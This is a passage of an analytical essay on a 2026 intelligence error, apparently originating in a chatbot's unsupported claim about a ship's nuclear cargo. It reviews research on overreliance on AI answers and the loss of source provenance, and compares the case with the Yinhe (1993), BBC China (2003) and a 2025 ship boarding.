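Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Most of the 18 studies they reviewed measured only whether people acted on the answer. The ship case is similarly unclear, because the analyst may never have doubted the answer, or may have doubted it but had no practical way to check it.

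General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes have little effect. In one study of medical students that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, such a warning had no significant effect on whether the students took the chatbot's advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better. For example, a notice that a tool often confuses companies with similar names might help an analyst more than a banner about errors in general.

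In a study that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, explanations led people to accept both right and wrong answers more often, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent prose has a similar effect, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

Links to sources generally reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, but they can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with a chatbot that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

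The harm came mostly from citations that seemed to support a false answer. When a physician was right and the chatbot was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the chatbot, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues relied on the physicians' own judgment of whether a citation supported the chatbot, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that an analyst could easily miss a false link between two companies, since the cited documents would be genuine.

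People also respond to what they hear about a system's reliability. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. This difference is reasonable if the descriptions are accurate. But an analyst might wrongly take a chatbot's presence on a classified network as proof that someone had tested its answers.

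People are also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra work, according to a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. If the analyst had to wait a day for another agency to send a file, or find an engineer with the right clearance, checking would have been much harder than opening a link.

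Time pressure has mixed effects. Under a tight time limit, the soldiers with AI did better than those without it because it helped them find facts. But Shaw and Nave found that people still followed a faulty chatbot both when they were short of time and when they were paid for right answers. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that, in financial analysts' ordinary work, generative AI made forecasts less accurate when the analysts' attention was stretched and had largely insignificant effects otherwise. Staff at a wartime headquarters are likely to be similarly stretched.

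Training has had limited success. The physicians in Pakistan still made mistakes after 20 hours of it. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for intelligence analysts, says that most of them get little training in what AI outputs represent. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a course helped 32 working analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones, but that is a different skill from noticing that a well-written paragraph draws the wrong conclusion from a real manifest.

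A well-chosen question may help more than general training. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, with various prompts to make them think. Asking them to examine a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase their mental load. Combining several prompts may have been useless or even harmful. For a suspect cargo, the equivalent question would be what the chatbot had assumed about the buyer and the goods.

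### A trusted format

The analyst also used AI to put the finding into a standard intelligence report, and this second use could have affected readers more than the first. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows where it came from, but the same claim in a standard report looks like the work of a person who has read the sources, compared them and had a colleague review the draft.

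Before language models, that impression was usually justified. Writing a clear report took hours, and an analyst who spent that long on a cargo would probably have noticed if no document identified it as nuclear. An AI can produce the same headings and measured tone in seconds, whether or not anyone has done that work.

This argument rests on how such reports are produced, and none of the experiments above tests it. A researcher could test it fairly easily by showing intelligence officers a false finding in two forms, a chatbot's answer and a formal report, and counting how many asked for the evidence behind each. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that an organization's branding makes it harder for people to judge an AI's answers, but they say few researchers have studied this.

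The report's content may also have discouraged questions. It "immediately set off alarm bells", according to Lillis and Cohen. Officers who believe that nuclear components are on their way to an enemy will naturally think about how to stop the ship, and asking for the original intercept could seem like a delay. This is a guess about their state of mind, but a commander can guard against the problem by having one officer check the evidence while the others plan.

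A label saying that AI had helped write the report might not have made readers much more skeptical. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1 percent of the time after advice from a human. In the nine-country survey, people gave more weight to a human than to an AI when both were described as extensively tested and trained, but more weight to the AI when both were described as still in testing. Neither experiment used intelligence reports, though. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the research center CETaS to study how to present intelligence produced with AI to senior decision-makers (CETaS 2024).

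A more specific label, such as "A chatbot identified the cargo, and no analyst has confirmed it", would be more useful because it would show a commander's staff exactly what to check. "Produced with AI assistance" could also describe a report in which a program had only corrected the spelling.

### How a report loses its provenance

Provenance is the record of where each statement in a report came from and what people or programs did to it. Small edits that each seem harmless can together erase that record.

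In the invented shipment of electrical converters from Blue Heron Electric, the chatbot might answer that the crates hold "converters, possibly of a type used in centrifuges", and link to the manifest and to an old report about a different seizure. A program that turns this answer into a formal report then writes "probable centrifuge components" and gives the sources as signals intelligence and open-source material. Another headquarters shortens this to "signals intelligence indicates nuclear components". On the commander's briefing slide, this becomes "Chinese ship carrying nuclear components".

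By then nobody reading the slide can tell that the intercept mentioned only converters, or that the nuclear connection came from a chatbot. A reader of the formal report might have asked what "probable" was based on, but the slide omits the word. It isn't known whether anything like this happened to the real report.

The military has not fully solved this problem. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* presents an Air Force intelligence unit's research question about how to verify that a language model's summaries remain traceable to their sources. The citations that Directive 206 requires help later readers only if each stays with its sentence when someone shortens the report.

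Circulating a report creates another danger, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. If two headquarters summarize the same report, a third may receive both summaries and think that two sources agree. Before the Iraq war, American agencies circulated about a hundred reports that all came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whose account of mobile biological weapons laboratories was false. Psychologists have also found since the 1970s that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, so even a reader who knows that two summaries have the same origin may find the claim a little more convincing after reading both.

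If a chatbot searches a database that already contains the false report, it may cite that report as evidence for the same claim. An analyst who asks again to check the cargo would then get an official-looking source for the false claim.

### What the late discovery shows about human review

Officials found the error and no one boarded the ship, which is evidence in favor of human review. Whoever asked about the report had enough authority, or enough help from someone with authority, to stop an operation already under way.

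There is also some evidence that professionals are more careful at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in real clinics. The researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their own notes and found none. A program did little better than chance at identifying which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help. But the researchers did not plant errors in the assessments, so the trial doesn't establish that the physicians would have caught one.

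However, the report had already got past its author and enough readers for the military to plan a boarding. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which human oversight often became "procedural rather than substantive", meaning that people went through the steps of a review without really examining the decision.

Adding reviewers helps only if they look at the evidence themselves. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer who examines the evidence misses a false claim half the time. If three reviewers examine the evidence independently, the claim gets past all of them one time in eight. If the second and third approve the claim because they assume the first has checked it, it gets through half the time. The ship report seems to have had many readers, few of whom checked it.

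One success is also weak evidence that review will catch the next error. A report that could lead to an armed boarding gets more scrutiny than one that adds a company to a watch list, so similar errors in routine reports may go unnoticed for years. If the final check had failed, the boarding party would probably have discovered the mistake when it opened the crates, after a confrontation with a Chinese crew. The review prevented that, but only after the false report had circulated and aircraft had taken off.

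The percentages in these experiments probably do not apply to a wartime command. Researchers plant errors in a third or half of the answers, sometimes more, to have enough errors to study. A good chatbot would be wrong less often on routine questions, which makes trusting it more reasonable but may also make its users less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Unlike most experimental participants, analysts also have colleagues to ask and careers to protect, but they may be exhausted and have many other reports to read.

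The experiments are more useful for identifying the conditions that make mistakes likely. People accept wrong answers more readily when checking is difficult, when the machine has been right before, and when a source seems to support the answer. All three conditions could easily have applied to the analyst, though none is known to have.

Commanders can also cause such errors even when the analyst isn't biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the leaders who wrote them are at fault. Nobody has reported such a procedure in the ship case. But the defense secretary had told the whole department to use AI every day, and an analyst without instructions for checking its answers could reasonably have assumed that someone else had made sure they were reliable.

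## Earlier intelligence on suspect ship cargoes

American officials had also been wrong about the cargo of a Chinese ship near Iran in 1993. In 2003 they correctly identified centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, and in November 2025 American forces reportedly boarded a ship taking Chinese goods to Iran. These cases help show which problems in 2026 came from using AI and which arise whenever someone has to identify the contents of a sealed container.

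### The Yinhe, 1993

The Chinese container ship Yinhe left the port of Dalian for the Persian Gulf on July 15, 1993. In early August, US intelligence officials said it was carrying "tens of tons" of chemicals to Iran's chemical weapons plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993). The suspected chemicals were thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve agents. Manufacturers also use them in ordinary products such as inks and pesticides.

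Earlier that summer, US intelligence had learned that Iran had placed a large order with China for such ingredients. Another report then linked chemicals to this ship. John Tkacik, the State Department's chief China intelligence analyst at the time, called it "solid gold intelligence" in a 2001 interview excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018). The intelligence went to the White House in the president's daily brief, and Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, insisted on acting. The government has never published it.

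Officials soon described the cargo in stronger terms than the intelligence supported. The Independent's *US cargo threat* quoted Secretary of State Warren Christopher as saying, "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship." Even if the intelligence was right, the ship was carrying raw materials, not weapons. The invented converters from Blue Heron Electric became "nuclear components" through a similar exaggeration, although no software was involved in the 1993 case.

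The Americans tried to check the cargo. In Singapore, according to Tkacik, customs officers found the suspect container listed on the ship's manifest. The containers stood too close together for anyone to open the doors, so the officers shone their flashlights into the hold and gave up. In Jakarta, American military attachés watched the ship for its entire twelve-hour stay. Neither check revealed anything about the container's contents. Tkacik was speaking from memory and got at least one date wrong, since he put the Jakarta stop in late August, when the ship had already been near the Gulf for weeks.

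The CIA feared that Chinese officials would get rid of the evidence if asked about the ship, so diplomats first asked the Foreign Ministry only whether Chinese law allowed such a sale. They raised the ship itself after it had left Chinese ports. China denied the accusation, and in early August it made the dispute public. President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to US congressmen, and China offered to let the cargo be checked at Dubai, according to The Independent.

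American warships and planes followed the Yinhe, and several Gulf states refused to let it dock. A supply vessel had to bring the crew food and water. The United States had no authority under international law to board the ship on the high seas (Los Angeles Times, *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran*, 1993), so it had to negotiate. The standoff lasted 24 days, according to *Yin He Incident*, the Clinton Library's guide to government records of the case.

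The two governments finally agreed on a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. It began on August 28 under Saudi and Chinese officials, with American experts present. Tkacik recalled that the delegation included about 23 people from the CIA. They went straight to the suspect container and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". The search then moved on to the other containers. The Roanoke Times' *China Rebukes U.S. Error* gives the total as 628. Inspectors found some chemicals, but apparently not the suspected consignment.

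On September 4, State Department spokesman Mike McCurry acknowledged that the search had found no evidence of the two chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. He called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologize. He said the information had come from "a number of credible sources" and that the dangers of proliferation required the government to act on such evidence. A senior official told the newspaper that he didn't care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because what mattered was that people noticed the United States would act.

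China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. The United States had just imposed sanctions over Chinese missile parts for Pakistan, and Chinese officials suggested that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. American officials were still confident about the missile parts four years later. Chinese media have since cited the Yinhe incident as one reason China built its own satellite navigation system, because they say the Americans cut off the ship's GPS signal. A false accusation against another Chinese ship in 2026 would have revived that grievance.

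### Why the chemicals were not there

Some officials insisted that the Yinhe had carried the chemicals at first and that somebody had secretly unloaded or dumped them. "We know it was on the front end, and after that who knows?" one told the Los Angeles Times. But the Americans had tracked and photographed the ship since Dalian and watched it in Jakarta, and it would have been hard to remove tens of tons of chemicals from a tightly packed hold unnoticed.

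Robert Einhorn, a State Department nonproliferation official, gave a fuller answer to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in April 1997. He said the government had information that someone intended to load certain goods onto the ship, "and so we assumed that they were". He still thought the original information was correct and offered to explain in a closed session why the goods had not been on board. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford, had given a compatible account in 1994, saying that the chemicals were on the ship's initial manifest but that Chinese customs had restricted them.

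Tkacik thought China might have deliberately fed false information to American intelligence, though he also considered bad luck possible. James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, said the United States "fell right into their trap", according to the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*. Neither produced evidence of a trap.

Einhorn's explanation seems most likely because it accounts for both the officials' confidence and the toys without requiring a plot or a secret transfer at sea. In his account, the intelligence was right about a plan, but people turned it into a false statement about a container. However, he was defending the intelligence agencies' work, and nobody outside the government can check his account. The Clinton Library lists two folders titled "Yin He Post Mortem", but most records on the incident remain closed.

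### The BBC China, 2003

Ten years later, American and British intelligence correctly identified a cargo of centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear program. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, was making the parts. The order came through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to several countries.

The CIA had penetrated the factory, according to a press account excerpted in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. Arms Control Wonk (2006) concluded from several published accounts that the agency's source was probably Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised the production. In August 2003, satellites tracked five containers of parts from Malaysia to Dubai. Somebody there relabeled the parts "used machinery" and moved them to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The Americans also had Khan under electronic surveillance,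 and in early October the National Security Agency received an intercept about him and his associate Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, according to The Washington Times (2004).

The accounts disagree about when the agencies found the shipment. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* reports that officials said they discovered it in late September. That is hard to reconcile with satellites following it in August. The officials may have left out the earlier events to protect their source in the factory, but that is a guess.

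The identification was strong because a person who had watched the factory make the parts could say what they were before anybody closed the crates. The ship's manifest did not list the seized cargo, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004). An analyst or a chatbot with only the manifest would probably have concluded that the ship was harmless.

The Americans did not have to storm the ship either. They informed the German government, which, along with the shipping company, helped them divert the BBC China to Taranto, in southern Italy, soon after it passed through the Suez Canal. A US Navy ship escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Investigators found several thousand components there, many in wooden boxes marked with the factory's name. The boxes filled five containers according to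 the Malaysian police, quoted in The Washington Times (2004), or six according to a German account.

Even this operation missed a lot. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* describes the load as the fourth from the Malaysian factory, so three others had presumably left unstopped. In March 2004 another consignment of centrifuge components arrived in Libya, having "escaped the attention" of the authorities that seized the BBC China, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency report quoted by Business Recorder. The wording suggests that these parts had been on the same ship, in which case the searchers removed the containers they knew about and left another on board.

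### The boarding in November 2025

A few months before the false report, a US special operations team boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized dual-use goods on their way from China to Iran, according to *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) in The Wall Street Journal. The goods had uses in conventional weapons, and the buyers were companies that obtain supplies for Iran's missile program. The cargo reportedly included spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can make guided missiles more precise, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025). The Americans destroyed the goods and let the ship sail on, according to *US forces raided ship headed to Iran from China in Indian Ocean*, a Reuters summary carried by Geo News.

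The public evidence for this boarding is about as thin as the evidence for the 2026 episode. It consists mainly of statements that unnamed officials made to one newspaper and that other outlets repeated. The officials did not name the ship. They told Faucon and Seligman that the United States had been tracking the shipment, but the published accounts don't explain how anyone identified the goods. The goods no longer exist, so outsiders can't check the identification. The boarding probably happened, but it is weaker evidence of good intelligence than the crates in Taranto.

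The November operation would still have made the 2026 claim easier to believe. Officers who knew about it had a recent example of American forces stopping a Chinese cargo of weapons-related goods at sea without a public crisis. That was a legitimate reason to take a new report seriously. But the seized goods were for conventional weapons, so the boarding supported a general suspicion of Chinese cargoes more than a claim about nuclear components.

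Einhorn also told the senators that in 1995 the United States had learned of a Chinese sale of custom-built ring magnets to Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. The sale was probably worth less than $70,000, and China's export controls treated the magnets as general commercial goods. An analyst who knew this history would have had good reason not to dismiss an ordinary-looking manifest entry.

The November boarding took place several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, probably inside the Pacific command's area, which may also help explain why SOCPAC had intelligence on a ship's manifest in 2026. If SOCPAC helped with the boarding, it would have had reason to keep following cargoes from China to the Gulf. This is speculation, because none of the accounts names the headquarters in charge.

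### The cases compared

| | Yinhe, 1993 | BBC China, 2003 | Boarding, 2025 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Information about a planned shipment | A source in the factory, satellites, intercepts | Not public | A chatbot's answer about intelligence on the manifest |
| Independent confirmation | Several sources, but apparently none who saw the contents | Yes, from different kinds of evidence | Unknown | None known |
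| Time for review | About six weeks | About two months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Inspection | In a Saudi port, with China's consent | In an Italian port, with the shipping company's help | Boarding at sea | None reported |
| Outcome | Suspected chemicals not on board | Centrifuge parts found, one consignment missed | Goods reportedly seized and destroyed | Error found before the boarding |

Having many sources did not help much in 1993. McCurry's "credible sources" may all have been describing the same plan. Five people's accounts of an order are good evidence that somebody placed it, but they do little to show that the goods are on a particular ship.

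No one corrected the mistake in the six weeks between the ship's departure and the search, although analysts from several agencies had a chance to object. Somebody asked whether the Chinese were setting them up, but the officials could not see into the container. Rereading the intelligence would probably have led them to the same conclusion, because it did concern chemicals for Iran.

The 2026 error seems to have been different. Schuler's account suggests that officials found it just by rereading the underlying intelligence. If so, the chatbot had added an unsupported inference to evidence that was already incomplete. But officials may also have used other information, in which case the two errors could be more alike.

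The war probably contributed more to the danger of the 2026 error than the use of a chatbot did. In 1993 the Americans had no right to board the ship, so they had to negotiate a search that China accepted, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. In 2026 American forces were already fighting in the region and got as far as preparing an armed boarding. A human analyst's mistake could have been just as dangerous under those conditions.

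The government has demanded strong evidence for measures much milder than boarding a ship. Einhorn told the senators that the standard for imposing legal sanctions on a Chinese exporter "has to be very high, indeed", partly because the law required proof that the exporter knew what the goods were for. It would be strange to accept weaker evidence for a boarding, since an armed clash with the crew can't be reversed the way mistaken sanctions can, although officials have less time to gather evidence when a ship is already under way.

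### What a chatbot may change

The speed of AI-assisted analysis is new. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, wrote that advanced AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET also describes an Army exercise in which 20 people using the Maven software did targeting work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. Targeting differs from identifying cargo, and most of the 2,000 were presumably not there to question the conclusions, but some of them would have known things that the 20 did not.

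The analyst in 2026 could also combine sources without asking anybody. In 1993 the case passed through the State Department, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and each had people who knew about Chinese exports or could watch the ship. An analyst who has to request a file from another agency will talk to someone who may know what is wrong with it. But none of those people stopped the mistaken Yinhe claim in 1993, so the old way of working might not have caught the 2026 error either.

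Faster drafting can lead to more false reports even if a chatbot makes no more mistakes per report than a person. A hypothetical office that writes five reports a week on suspect cargoes, 2 percent of them false, will send out a false one about every ten weeks. If it uses AI to write 50 equally accurate reports a week, it will send out a false one about every week. Each report will also get less attention unless the number of reviewers grows tenfold.

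Chatbots could also improve this work. A program that compared shipping records might have noticed that a precision engineering factory was sending "used machinery" to Libya through Dubai, and an analyst could then have investigated. Chatbots may also make mistakes easier to trace. More than thirty years after the Yinhe, the public still has no full explanation of that error. An investigator with the chatbot's log, if there is one, might explain the 2026 error within a day.

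### How far the comparison goes

These four cases, only one of which involved a chatbot, are too few to show how often cargo intelligence is wrong or whether chatbots make it worse. They also span 33 years in which ships, weapons programs and surveillance all changed. And the agencies had been watching Khan's network closely before the BBC China sailed, which they cannot do for most exporters.

These cases are also unusual because they became public. China publicized the Yinhe dispute itself. American officials talked about the BBC China after Libya had agreed to give up its weapons programs, when they could present the operation as a success. Unnamed people told reporters about the other two. A search that finds nothing may never become public if neither government wants to complain about it, and a false report may also stay unknown if a supervisor rejects it before anyone acts on it.

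Choosing other cases could easily make intelligence on Chinese cargoes in 1993 look rather good. In another case at a Saudi port, in December 1993, three months after the Yinhe search, authorities seized Chinese ammonium perchlorate, a rocket fuel ingredient, from a German ship called the Asian Senator. The chemical was bound for Iraq under a false label, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*.

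A fair test would need a list of every cargo that American agencies flagged over several years, showing whether an analyst had used a chatbot and what inspectors found. The government may have such records for the ships it searched. It probably never learned what most of the others were carrying.
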